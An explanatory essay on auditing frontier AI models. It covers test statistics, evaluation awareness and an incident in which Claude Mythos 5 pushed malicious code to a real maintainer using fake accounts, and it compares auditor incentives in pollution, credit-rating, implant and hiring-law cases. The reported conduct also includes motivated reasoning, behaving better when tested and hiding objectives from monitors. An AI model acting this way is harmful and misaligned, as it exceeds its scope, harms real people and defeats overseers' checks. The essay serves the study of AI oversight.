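If a model passes 10,000 tests without a failure, the upper bound on its failure rate is about 3 in 10,000. The true rate may be zero, but the tests can't rule out up to 30,000 failures in 100 million uses. To lower that limit to 100 failures, the auditor would need about 3 million tests without a failure. Whether a customer accepts the higher limit might depend on the type of failure, since 30,000 rude replies are more tolerable than 30,000 attempts to break into someone's computer.

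The bound no longer holds if the model can recognise that it is being tested (evaluation awareness) and behaves better when it does. If it recognises half of the 10,000 tests and always behaves well in those, only the other 5,000 are informative, and the upper bound doubles to 6 in 10,000. If it recognises 99% of them, only 100 are informative, and the bound rises to about 3 in 100, or 3 million failures in 100 million uses. If it recognises all of them, the tests set no limit on how often it fails in real use.

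An auditor seldom knows what share of tests a model recognised as tests. The scenarios that most tempt a model to misbehave may also be the easiest to recognise, in which case the tests it did not recognise would provide little evidence about the behaviour that worries people most.

The starting point of a test can matter just as much. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, found no case in which Claude Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 or a preview of Opus 4.5 sabotaged AI safety research, but it cautioned that a sophisticated model might do so only when confident of success. In a later round, the institute again found no unprompted sabotage. But when it started models in tasks where sabotage had already begun, Mythos Preview actively continued it 7% of the time, while Opus 4.7 never did.

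### The UK test of Claude Mythos 5

In July 2026, UK AISI was testing how well AI agents could hack, not whether they were aligned. It asked them to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to its *Incident Report*, it gave the agents open internet access and disabled some safety filters to see everything they could do.

Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only by invitation, acted against real people and organisations outside the exercise in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, and the institute found no resulting harm.

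The nine runs do not measure how often the model fails for ordinary customers, who do not use it under these conditions. According to The Record, the institute said that the way it designed the test had partly enabled the behaviour, but that it had not expected behaviour this severe.

The transcripts did not settle what had gone wrong. In August, the institute's researchers still did not know when the agent had realized it was acting in the real world, or how far it had believed the scenario was fictional, according to Axios. A model that attacks someone because it mistakes them for a fictional character might need better information, which is a different problem from a model attacking someone it knows to be real.

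The institute replayed the worst run, starting just before the attack, with a simulator in place of the internet. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) edited the summary of earlier work that the model relied on, inserting up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then either asked the model about the situation or let it continue its task.

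With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be out of scope and would harm a real person. When it carried on with the task, it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 additions. The researchers then added a section telling it not to attack, but it still attacked in three of 25 runs.

An auditor who had only interviewed Mythos 5 would therefore have thought it much better behaved than it was. Five other models also attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. For three of them, though, the gap between what they said and what they did nearly disappeared when they were asked only whether the maintainer was real.

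Järviniemi and colleagues also examined the reasons Mythos 5 gave for thinking that the maintainer was simulated. In 90% of its answers, it cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, which many human programmers keep in their projects. In 12%, it treated dates in 2026 as a sign that the environment was fake, although the year was 2026. Every clearly invalid reason the researchers found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was not real, which would have made the attack acceptable. They call this "motivated reasoning".

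The researchers suspect that Anthropic's training favoured models that reach whatever conclusion lets them finish a task. They could not confirm this because they lacked detailed information about the training. Good training records, open to outsiders, could help settle the question. The researchers did have the model's full written reasoning, and say they could not have understood the incident at all without it.

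### Why newer models did better

To find out how common the behaviour was, the institute built 100 simulated hacking challenges and tested eight models on them. In each challenge, the model could try to get malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given for not doing so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
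| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both scored zero, but their written reasoning suggests different reasons. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be out of scope or harmful. GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles, so it might attack if the obstacles were smaller.

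The earlier formula gives an upper bound of 1% for Opus 5.5 after 300 clean runs. But the institute ran each of the 100 challenges three times, and a repeat provides less information than a new challenge would. If the repeats added no information, the bound would be 3%. Both figures are valid only if Opus 5.5 would behave the same way when it didn't suspect a test.

Järviniemi and colleagues had reason to doubt that assumption. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in its written reasoning in only 2% of runs, but when asked about the purpose of the exercise, it identified alignment testing in 45% of its answers. Newer Anthropic models seldom or never attacked, but they also suspected an alignment test much more often, so the researchers could not tell how much of the improvement came from better alignment and how much from greater awareness of being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's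 Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about the explanation.

A model may also behave worse in a test because it thinks its surroundings are fake and nobody can get hurt. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra wrote in its reasoning that its tools were returning fabricated results, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and under 10% for the other models. GPT-6 Astra was right, which makes its 32% attack rate hard to interpret. It might attack less often on the real internet, though its attacks broke the rules of the exercise even if the targets were simulated.

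A model's suspicion that its situation is simulated is sometimes wrong. OpenAI found signs of such suspicion in 0.76% of its internal traffic, which was real work, and Mythos 5 attacked a real person while stating that the person was simulated. The institute therefore recommends treating misbehaviour in a simulation as important evidence even when the model writes that nothing around it is real.

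### When written reasoning is not enough

The figures for unprompted awareness come from what models write while they work, so they don't include cases where a model recognises a test but doesn't write that it has. Such cases may become more common. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

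This is one reason Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies how models work internally, announced a change of direction on 3 December 2026. The team had mainly tried to fully explain the mechanisms inside neural networks. It now concentrates on work that could improve safety immediately or within six to 18 months, including ways to spot misaligned behaviour from a model's internal activity. Smith's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explained that Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change by December 2025.

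Anthropic already bases some of its monitoring on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, but Lindsey's team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. An outside auditor would also need access to the model's internals to use such tools, and many audits do not include that access.

Anthropic also warned investors in its prospectus, Nolan reported, that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives or behaviour, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". The institute's results and Lindsey's account make this warning credible. A developer could therefore keep better records every year and still become less sure whether its models are aligned.

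### What imperfect audits still catch

Supporters of audits can reply that an audit can be useful without proving that a model is aligned. One recorded attack shows that a model will attack in some circumstances, but no number of clean runs can show that it never will. Audits are therefore better at exposing bad models than at certifying good ones, and a developer that learns about a flaw early can delay a release or restrict what the model may do.

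Combining methods also helps. If two methods each find 35% of flaws and their misses are unrelated, together they find about 58%. Sheshadri and colleagues saw some of this benefit. In 41 of 64 attempts, an automated tool called Petri found models that gave in to users' mistaken claims, compared with 17 for ordinary chat, but it was worse than chat at finding some other behaviours. But both methods may miss the same flaws in models that hide them well.

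Even preparing for an outside review can reveal problems. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems. While gathering transcripts to share with METR in August, it found a fourth incident in a set the search had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe.

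Keeping records and letting an outsider read them clearly helped here. But the fourth incident happened in January, so the evidence had been in Anthropic's files for about seven months. Anthropic's analysis also suggested that its monitoring system would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in one of these incidents, because the model's false justifications made its actions look legitimate.

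A developer may find a flaw without being able to fix it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames the incidents, including the one in Britain, partly on poor operational security. It also identifies two alignment problems, motivated reasoning and a willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had already described both in its system cards, the reports it publishes about its models. Its tests had therefore found both problems, but the models still attacked real targets.

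## How far audits can be trusted when the audited company pays

An outside auditor must be willing to report the flaws it finds in a model. A developer that chooses and pays its auditor can hire a more lenient one next year, and the auditor knows this. Brundage and colleagues warn that competition for such contracts can reduce audits to "rubber stamping", sometimes without the auditors noticing their own bias.

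### What an honest report costs the auditor

A harsh report can lose the auditor a client, while a false one can bring a penalty if anybody finds out. Where the truth is unflattering, an auditor that cares only about money will report it if

r × V < c × F

Here r is the chance that a harsh report loses the client, V is the profit the auditor expects from keeping that client, c is the chance that someone exposes a false report, and F is what the auditor would then lose.

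Suppose an auditor expects to earn $1 million in profit from a developer over five years, and a harsh report has a 50% chance of ending the contract. Giving an honest but harsh report then costs the auditor $500,000 on average. If someone re-checks one report in five and catches every false report among those checked, the penalty for a false report has to exceed $2.5 million to make honesty more profitable. But if the developer cannot replace the auditor, a harsh report has no chance of ending the contract, and almost any penalty is enough.

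An auditor can depend on a developer without taking its money. METR accepts no payment for its work at Anthropic, but it needs Anthropic to keep giving it access. Brundage and colleagues point out that developers volunteer for evaluations and have a lot of say over the terms, so evaluators may avoid findings that could lose them access to the next model. Donors may counter this pressure on a nonprofit, since they have little reason to fund an evaluator that flatters developers.

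The pressure is greater still when employees check their own company's work. America's aviation regulator let Boeing employees certify aircraft parts on its behalf. By the time of the 737 MAX, whose two crashes killed 346 people, they were certifying 96% of the parts. Brundage and colleagues report that in internal surveys, 39% of these employees perceived undue pressure from management and 29% feared consequences if they raised safety concerns.

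### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on this conflict of interest comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, which has required its most polluting factories to submit yearly audits since 1996. Private auditors visit each factory three times a year, measure its pollution and report to the state regulator. Most of the factories choose and pay their own auditors. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with 473 of these factories, mostly textile plants.

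Gujarat already had rules meant to keep auditors honest. An audit firm could serve the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could ban auditors who cheated. But factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant would cost the auditor about 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

The researchers randomly selected about half the factories for a new system. They assigned each of these factories an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

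| | Factory chooses and pays | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings of airborne particles that fell just below the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Back-checkers' readings that fell in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings for all pollutants that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit for airborne particles, while the back-checkers found that 59% did. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%.

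In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. They reported more pollution at factories that had not chosen them than at factories that had, so the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. This is encouraging because some psychologists have argued that auditors deeply involved with a client cannot be impartial under any rules.

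Average pollution from the factories also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, a measure of how much readings vary between factories. A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of that difference, and capping their readings shrinks the effect to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed.

The dirtiest factories probably made the largest cuts in pollution because they had the most to fear from an honest audit. The regulator threatened closure or cut off power in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than 1.5 times the limit.

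Duflo and colleagues tested the reforms as a package, so they cannot say how much each part contributed. The pollution that auditors reported jumped when they began to be paid by accuracy, which is some evidence for that part. The package did nothing about factories that avoided audits altogether, and about 30% of factories in each group filed no report in the first year.

### Credit ratings before 2008

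Before the financial crisis, banks that packaged mortgages into securities paid agencies such as Moody's to rate them. A bank could ask several agencies for a preliminary opinion and hire the most generous. Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated triple-A in 2006, according to the US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission.

Duflo and colleagues cite two studies that link such errors to the agencies' commercial interests. Griffin and Tang found that one agency's surveillance team judged complex debt securities more accurately than its more business-minded ratings team, and that the gap between the teams' assessments predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared an agency paid by the companies it rated with one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings differed more where the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

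The agencies' models also underestimated the chance that house prices would fall across the whole country at once. An agency with no financial interest in the result could have made the same mistake. AI auditors could likewise have both weak tests and a client they want to keep.

### The PIP breast implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel it had declared. An estimated 300,000 women received PIP implants. European law required the company to have a private certifier, known as a notified body, approve its design and quality controls. PIP hired the German testing company TÜV Rheinland.

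TÜV visited PIP's breast implant factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, always by appointment, and PIP's staff hid the evidence of unapproved silicone beforehand. TÜV never inspected the company's business records or had an implant tested. French government inspectors found the silicone in 2010, after surgeons had reported unusual numbers of ruptures.

TÜV said that PIP had deceived it, and the fraud is not evidence that TÜV softened its findings to keep a client. A randomly assigned certifier would probably also have missed the unapproved silicone if it had announced its visits and skipped the purchase records. A surprise visit might have exposed the fraud, and so might comparing how much approved gel PIP bought with how many implants it sold. The EU now requires notified bodies to make an unannounced visit at least once every five years.

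Courts disagreed about whether TÜV should pay. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, sued it for €40,000. In 2017, the EU's Court of Justice held that notified bodies such as TÜV had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records, but had to act on any evidence that a device might not comply. It left damages to national law, and Germany's highest civil court rejected Schmitt's claim. In 2020, the same German court accepted that a notified body can owe patients damages if it breaches its duties.

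French courts were harder on TÜV. In January 2017, a court in Toulon ordered it to pay €60 million in provisional compensation to about 20,000 women, and a Paris appeal court found it negligent in 2021.

### New York City's bias audits

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that rely heavily on AI hiring tools to hire an independent auditor every year and post a summary of the audit results. The auditor calculates how often the tool favours applicants of each sex and race. If the tool advances 50% of men and 40% of women, the impact ratio for women is 40 ÷ 50, or 0.8. Federal regulators generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, but the city's law sets no minimum.

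For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched for the audits of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The study found audits from 18 employers and notices telling applicants about the tool from 13. The other employers may not have broken the law, because some may not use these tools, and those that do can decide for themselves whether they rely on a tool heavily enough for the law to apply. Of 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

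The published results looked good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But auditors told researchers on a companion study that many, if not most, tools on the market fall below that level. Several said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Wright and colleagues suggest that lawyers may consider it safer to withhold an audit than to publish evidence that could be used in a discrimination suit. The city's fine is at most $1,500 a day for each violation. The auditors in those cases may have been honest, but the clients decided whether the public saw the results.

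*Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024), the companion study, drew on interviews with 17 experts and practitioners. Many had audited companies they already had a relationship with. Some sold advice alongside their audits, and two said the advice was more lucrative. American law forbids financial auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit, but Local Law 144 contains little about independence beyond a ban on having a financial interest. Some employers did their own audits, reasoning that another department counted as independent.

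The interviews also suggest that an auditor could easily shape the result. One interviewee said that an auditor acting in bad faith could choose the rows of a client's data that gave "stellar results". Another described a client that had no data on applicants' gender and assumed that half were women.

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected all 116 bias audits they could find up to November 2024. These covered about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. Most reported no ratio below 0.8, the level that suggests discrimination, but data on race or sex were missing for so many applicants that the true ratios could often have been below that level.

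The city's enforcement was weak too. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes a review that the state comptroller published in December 2025. The responsible city agency had found one problem in 32 published audits, but the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. When the staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, 75% never reached the agency. The agency has agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations.

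### Random assignment and pooled fees

The Gujarat results support random assignment and pooled fees, but only in combination with back-checks. Duflo and colleagues explain why each might fail alone. If a pool pays the auditor but the company still chooses it, the company can look for a lenient one. If an outsider assigns the auditor but nobody checks its work, the company can bribe the auditor. If the fixed fee is too low, the auditor can't afford to take the measurements.

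Companies and legislators have seldom accepted a system in which a third party assigns the auditor. In 2010, the US Senate voted to let a public board assign rating agencies to complex securities, but the final law ordered a study instead, and regulators never adopted the plan. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that in every market they knew of, the audited party hired its auditor directly.

AI developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, have so far chosen their own outside assessors. Illinois will forbid audit fees that depend on the findings, but developers will still choose and pay their auditors. Even an auditor on a fixed fee has a reason to please the developer, which can hire someone else the next year.

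Brundage and colleagues list several other possible payers, including insurers, a pool run by a regulator, business customers and an industry-wide levy. They do not recommend one, because there is little evidence beyond a few studies such as the Gujarat experiment. They see insurers as natural employers of auditors because insurers lose money when they misjudge a risk. But an insurer has this incentive to judge risk accurately only for losses it covers, and the largest frontier AI risks have little or no insurance.

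A pool would not be expensive. An audit at the second assurance level costs roughly $1 million, so five developers could each be audited twice a year if each paid $2 million a year into the pool. An assigned auditor would also need a legal right to access the developer's systems, which funding alone does not provide, and time to learn how the company works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than one year when learning about a client takes a lot of effort, as it surely does with a frontier developer.

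### An auditor of auditors

Brundage and colleagues want a nonprofit body, with government-approved standards, that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. Its inspectors examine a selection of each audit firm's work.

Such inspections appear to help. Lamoreaux's *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (2016) compared foreign auditors of companies listed in America. Auditors whose countries allowed the board's inspections were more likely to warn that a client might fail, and to report weak financial controls, than auditors whose countries blocked them. But inspections have not made audits reliable. In 2023, the board's staff found that auditors had failed to gather enough evidence for their opinions in 46% of the audits reviewed,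 though the staff deliberately pick some of the riskier audits.

An overseer also needs the skill and willingness to find mistakes. In Gujarat, the threat of a ban had little effect until someone repeated the auditors' measurements. New York's agency noticed only one of the 17 potential problems in the material it reviewed.

Frontier AI does not yet have a body that polices its auditors, and the closest equivalents are only planned. California will designate private verification organisations once it has written its criteria, and a draft federal bill would let a government centre suspend such organisations. In December 2025, METR, Transluce and other evaluators set up the AI Evaluator Forum to coordinate shared standards, but it does not police evaluators. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has announced that anyone will repeat a sample of its assessors' work.

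An overseer could test auditors by planting flaws for them to find. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by Rahman, in which whoever hires a monitor secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it. AuditBench already includes models built with hidden flaws. If an overseer mixed such models in with real ones, it could measure how often each auditor found the problem and reported it. The developer would have to cooperate, and an auditor might guess which models had been planted.

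### Cooling-off periods

An auditor who hopes to work for a company may go easy on it. Brundage and colleagues want waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors in either direction. American law already makes members of a financial audit team wait a year before taking certain senior finance jobs at the client.

Research on credit rating analysts gives mixed support for making auditors wait before they join a company they audited. *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) found that analysts became more generous to their future employers shortly before changing jobs. But Kempf's *The Job Rating Game* (2020) found that investment banks tended to hire the more accurate analysts, so the hope of such a job can also encourage good work. A waiting period weakens both the incentive to favor a future employer and the incentive to be accurate.

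A cooling-off rule would be hard to apply in AI because so few people evaluate frontier models. At the start of 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that specialist nonprofits and government institutes had only a few hundred full-time staff evaluating the safety of frontier AI. METR had between 21 and 50 employees, and Apollo Research had 15 to 20. The people who know most about how frontier models work often learned it at a developer, and a two-year ban would keep them out of auditing for longer than some models stay on the market. Barring people only from audits of their former employer would exclude fewer of them. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI included a cooling-off rule when it announced its arrangements with assessors.

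### Liability for careless auditors

If people harmed by a careless audit could sue the auditor, a false report would cost the auditor more. Courts have been cautious about allowing such suits. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court held that accountants who had carelessly approved a company's balance sheet did not owe negligence damages to a lender who relied on it. The judges feared that one mistake could leave an auditor owing unlimited sums to strangers, but they left auditors liable for fraud.

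Courts can be more willing to allow claims against an endorser when somebody is physically hurt. In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a California appeal court let a woman who was hurt when she slipped in new shoes sue the publisher of *Good Housekeeping*, whose seal of approval had helped sell the shoes. An AI auditor that publicly vouches for a chatbot's safety could face a similar claim. METR's reports are much harder to read as endorsements because they include long lists of caveats.

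The rating agencies eventually paid for some of their errors. In 2015, seven years after the crisis, Standard & Poor's settled with the federal government and several states for $1.375 billion, without admitting that it had broken the law.

A high risk of lawsuits can also lead auditors to restrict the use of their work, as credit rating agencies did in 2010. That year, Congress removed a rule that had shielded them from some claims over ratings quoted in securities filings. The agencies then refused to let issuers quote their ratings. New sales of some asset-backed securities stalled because the rules required those ratings, and the regulator had to waive the requirement within days.

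AI auditors could withdraw more easily, since no law yet requires their work, and most could not pay a large judgment. In the earlier example, an honest report cost the auditor $500,000. If the auditor has only $5 million to lose and a lawsuit has a 5% chance of exposing a false report, the expected cost of lying is $250,000. Liability alone would not keep that auditor honest, even if a court awarded more than $5 million in damages.

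Brundage and colleagues propose some legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow established best practices. They want to avoid a gap in liability, so a careless auditor would presumably still be liable. But a court would need to know what a careful AI audit looks like, and best practices are still being developed.

### Few auditors and no agreed limits

Duflo and colleagues caution that their results from Gujarat may not apply in other sectors. Gujarat had dozens of audit firms, legal limits for each pollutant, standard ways to measure them and a regulator that could cut off a factory's electricity. Frontier AI currently has none of these advantages, although Illinois will be able to fine developers from 2028.

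Having few auditors could help, because each has a valuable reputation to protect. If METR were found to have concealed a serious danger, it could lose the trust of every government and donor it deals with. But valuable reputations were not enough to keep the three big rating agencies reliable. Having few developers to audit also makes auditors more reluctant to offend any of them, since an auditor with four clients loses a quarter of its work if one leaves. The shortage of auditors may ease if demand grows, as it did in consumer product testing.

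The lack of agreed limits is harder to overcome. Back-checks worked in Gujarat because a second person could measure the same chimney with the same equipment. An overseer of AI audits could similarly check claims about a company's conduct, such as which safety tests it ran. But if one auditor rates a model's risk "low" and a second rates it "moderate", the overseer cannot tell from the disagreement alone whether the first was protecting a client.

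## Why certified safety might command a higher price, and what tests of certificates show

A good audit report is worth little to a careful developer if a careless rival can get the same report from a lenient auditor. Buyers who suspect this will not pay extra for a product with a good report. Economists described the underlying problem in the 1970s, using second-hand cars and job applicants as examples.

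### Why a seller would pay for a check

George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) starts from the fact that used-car sellers know more about a car's faults than buyers do. Sellers can also know more than buyers about a product's safety. Suppose buyers will pay 100 for a product they believe is safe and 60 for one they believe is unsafe. A safe product costs 85 to make and an unsafe one costs 50. If half the sellers offer the safe product but buyers can't tell which, buyers will pay about 80. Sellers of the safe product would lose 5 on every sale, so they leave the market. Buyers then realise that only unsafe products remain, and the price falls to 60. This is adverse selection, and it also hurts buyers, who can no longer find the safe product they would have paid 100 for.

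Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) describes a way to reveal hidden quality. An employer can't see how able an applicant is, but can infer it from a degree if less able people find the degree too hard to earn. In Spence's model, this works even if the applicant learned nothing useful at university, because a signal only has to be harder for less able candidates to obtain than for more able ones.

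An audit can work in the same way. Suppose it costs 10, and the auditor passes every safe seller and fails every unsafe one. A safe seller with a certificate receives 100 instead of 60, so it gains 30 after paying the auditor. An unsafe seller would pay 10 and still fail, so it doesn't apply.

Real auditors make mistakes. If an unsafe seller passes with probability q, its expected gain from applying is

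40q − 10

This is positive once q exceeds one quarter. If the auditor passes one unsafe applicant in five, an unsafe seller needs five audits on average to get one certificate. Those audits cost 50, more than the 40 the certificate brings in. If the auditor passes one in two, a certificate costs 20 on average, so unsafe sellers apply.

The certificate becomes less reliable if the auditor passes half the unsafe sellers. Out of every 100 sellers, it then certifies 50 safe ones and 25 unsafe ones. Buyers who understand that a third of certified products are unsafe will pay only about 87. After the audit fee, a safe seller keeps 77, which no longer covers its costs, so it leaves the market, as it would have without a certificate. The premium therefore depends on the auditor's accuracy, and safe sellers lose money when the auditor certifies unsafe ones.

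### Why the audit fee would not deter an unsafe developer

In general, an unsafe seller applies if q, its chance of passing, is greater than the audit fee divided by the premium. For frontier AI, that ratio could be tiny. If a $1 million audit could bring in $100 million of extra profit, an unsafe developer would apply if its chance of passing was above 1%. The AuditBench experiments were not real audits, but the auditing agent missed the planted behaviour in 42% of attempts with its best tool, which is far above that 1% threshold.

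Making failure expensive works much better. Suppose the auditor publishes every result, and a bad one costs the developer $100 million in lost business. The unsafe developer's expected gain, in millions of dollars, is then

100q − 1 − 100(1 − q)

It now applies only if its chance of passing is above 50.5%, so even an auditor that missed 42% of flaws would deter it. A scheme can easily lose this advantage. Under New York's hiring law, for example, employers could pay for a bias audit and then decline to post it.

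Akerlof and Spence both assumed that sellers know the quality of what they sell. But a developer may not know that its model has a hidden objective, and would then apply for certification in good faith. Deterrence cannot prevent that kind of failure, and only better tests will find it.

A developer could also signal safety without an auditor by offering a guarantee. Suppose a seller promises 100 to any buyer its product harms. If a safe product harms 5% of buyers and an unsafe one harms 50%, the promise costs the safe seller 5 per sale and the unsafe seller 50. The unsafe seller can't profit from copying it. Tomei and colleagues report that some AI providers have offered customers unlimited indemnities to keep up sales. OpenAI's standard business terms mostly cap what it owes at a year's fees, so they don't provide this signal. A guarantee to customers also doesn't cover anyone else the model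 might harm.

### Trust seals on websites

The closest thing to a direct test of adverse selection in certificates comes from the early web. Users could not easily tell which sites would send them a lot of junk mail or infect their computers, so organisations such as TRUSTe charged sites up to $7,999 a year to display a seal.

Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, checked about half a million popular sites against data from SiteAdvisor, a company on whose advisory board he sat. SiteAdvisor gave each site a fresh email address and counted the junk mail it received. It also installed the site's downloads on a virtual computer and scanned for spyware. Of the 924 sites with a TRUSTe seal, 5.4% proved untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of sites without one. The gap remained when Edelman controlled for a site's traffic and type, and when he looked only at complex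 sites with more ways to fail.

A certificate should raise a buyer's confidence only if

P(certified | safe) > P(certified | unsafe)

In Edelman's data, TRUSTe had certified a larger share of untrustworthy sites (3.8 per 1,000) than of trustworthy ones (1.7 per 1,000).

TRUSTe relied mainly on what applicants reported about themselves. It had reportedly revoked two certificates in ten years, and it decided that none of the 3,416 complaints it had received since January 2003 required a member to change anything. One site with the seal, Maxmoolah.com, generated 485 emails a week to a single test address.

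TRUSTe (2006) replied that its checks were rigorous, that 12% of applicants did not earn the seal, and that every successful applicant had to change something first. A better defence was that its rules neither banned bundled adware nor limited how many emails a site could send, so a site could obey them and still fail SiteAdvisor's tests. But this did little to help someone who took the seal as a general sign of honesty. A customer could likewise misread an AI developer's data protection certificate as evidence that its model is safe.

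Sellers can profit from a certificate even if it is unreliable, so a price premium doesn't prove that certified sellers are any better. Edelman cites research by Baye and Morgan which found that merchants with seals on comparison-shopping sites could charge more without losing customers. Edelman suggests that some users never learn what a seal means, or learn it slowly. Reputable companies founded the seal issuer TRUSTe, and none of its 28 members in January 1998 later proved untrustworthy. By January 2006, 3.4% of its 1,554 members were untrustworthy, and the newer members were benefiting from the reputation of the older ones.

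A rival scheme, BBBOnLine's privacy seal, examined applicants in more detail. Three of its 287 sites in the sample, or about 1%, were untrustworthy, but 287 sites are too few to be sure they were better than average. The detailed checks also made the scheme slow. It had a backlog of applications, had issued only 631 certificates, and eventually closed to new applicants.

### Hygiene grades in Los Angeles

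In January 1998, Los Angeles County began giving restaurants a card with a hygiene grade, and most cities in the county soon made restaurants display it in the window. Restaurants had been inspected for years, but the cards made the results easier for customers to see. Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), matched inspections with sales tax records for 13,544 restaurants. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not change with its hygiene score. Afterwards, an A raised a restaurant's revenue by about 5% compared with a B, and inspection scores rose by about 5%.

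This is good evidence that buyers will reward safety they can see. The study could not separate the effect of higher prices from that of extra customers, but either counts as a market premium.

It is less clear whether the food became safer. Jin and Leslie also found a 20% fall in hospital admissions for food-related illness, which officials and commentators later cited in debates over similar schemes elsewhere. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, extended the hospital data to cover 1983 to 2009 and concluded that the result does not hold up. A severe salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California before the cards were introduced, and illness then fell across the region. When Ho and colleagues applied the original method to neighbouring counties that had not changed their restaurant grading, they found the same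 apparent effect.

Jin and Leslie defended their conclusion in a 2019 reply, but acknowledged that the fall in illness in Los Angeles was not statistically significant compared with the rest of Southern California. Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the results on revenue and scores. Restaurants with an A may therefore have earned a premium for safety without any measurable fall in illness.

### Certificates for how a company is run

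Most certificates that an AI developer can buy today cover how it is managed. The best-known management standard, ISO 9001, sets requirements for the procedures a company uses to control quality. A private certifier checks that the procedures exist and that staff follow them, but does not grade the product.

Levine and Toffel (2010), in *Quality Management and Job Quality*, studied nearly 1,000 Californian companies, pairing those that adopted ISO 9001 with similar companies that did not. The adopters were far less likely to go out of business, and those that survived had faster growth in sales and employment. Companies that already expected to grow may have been more likely to seek a certificate, perhaps because a big customer had asked for one, and matching can't rule this out. Even so, this is the most encouraging evidence for a developer that hopes to profit from certified governance.

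The chemical industry's experience is much less encouraging. In 1989, five years after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, the industry's American trade association launched Responsible Care. Members had to adopt ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to have programmes for reducing pollution but set no numerical targets for the reductions. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Companies assessed their own progress, and the association had not expelled anyone for falling short.

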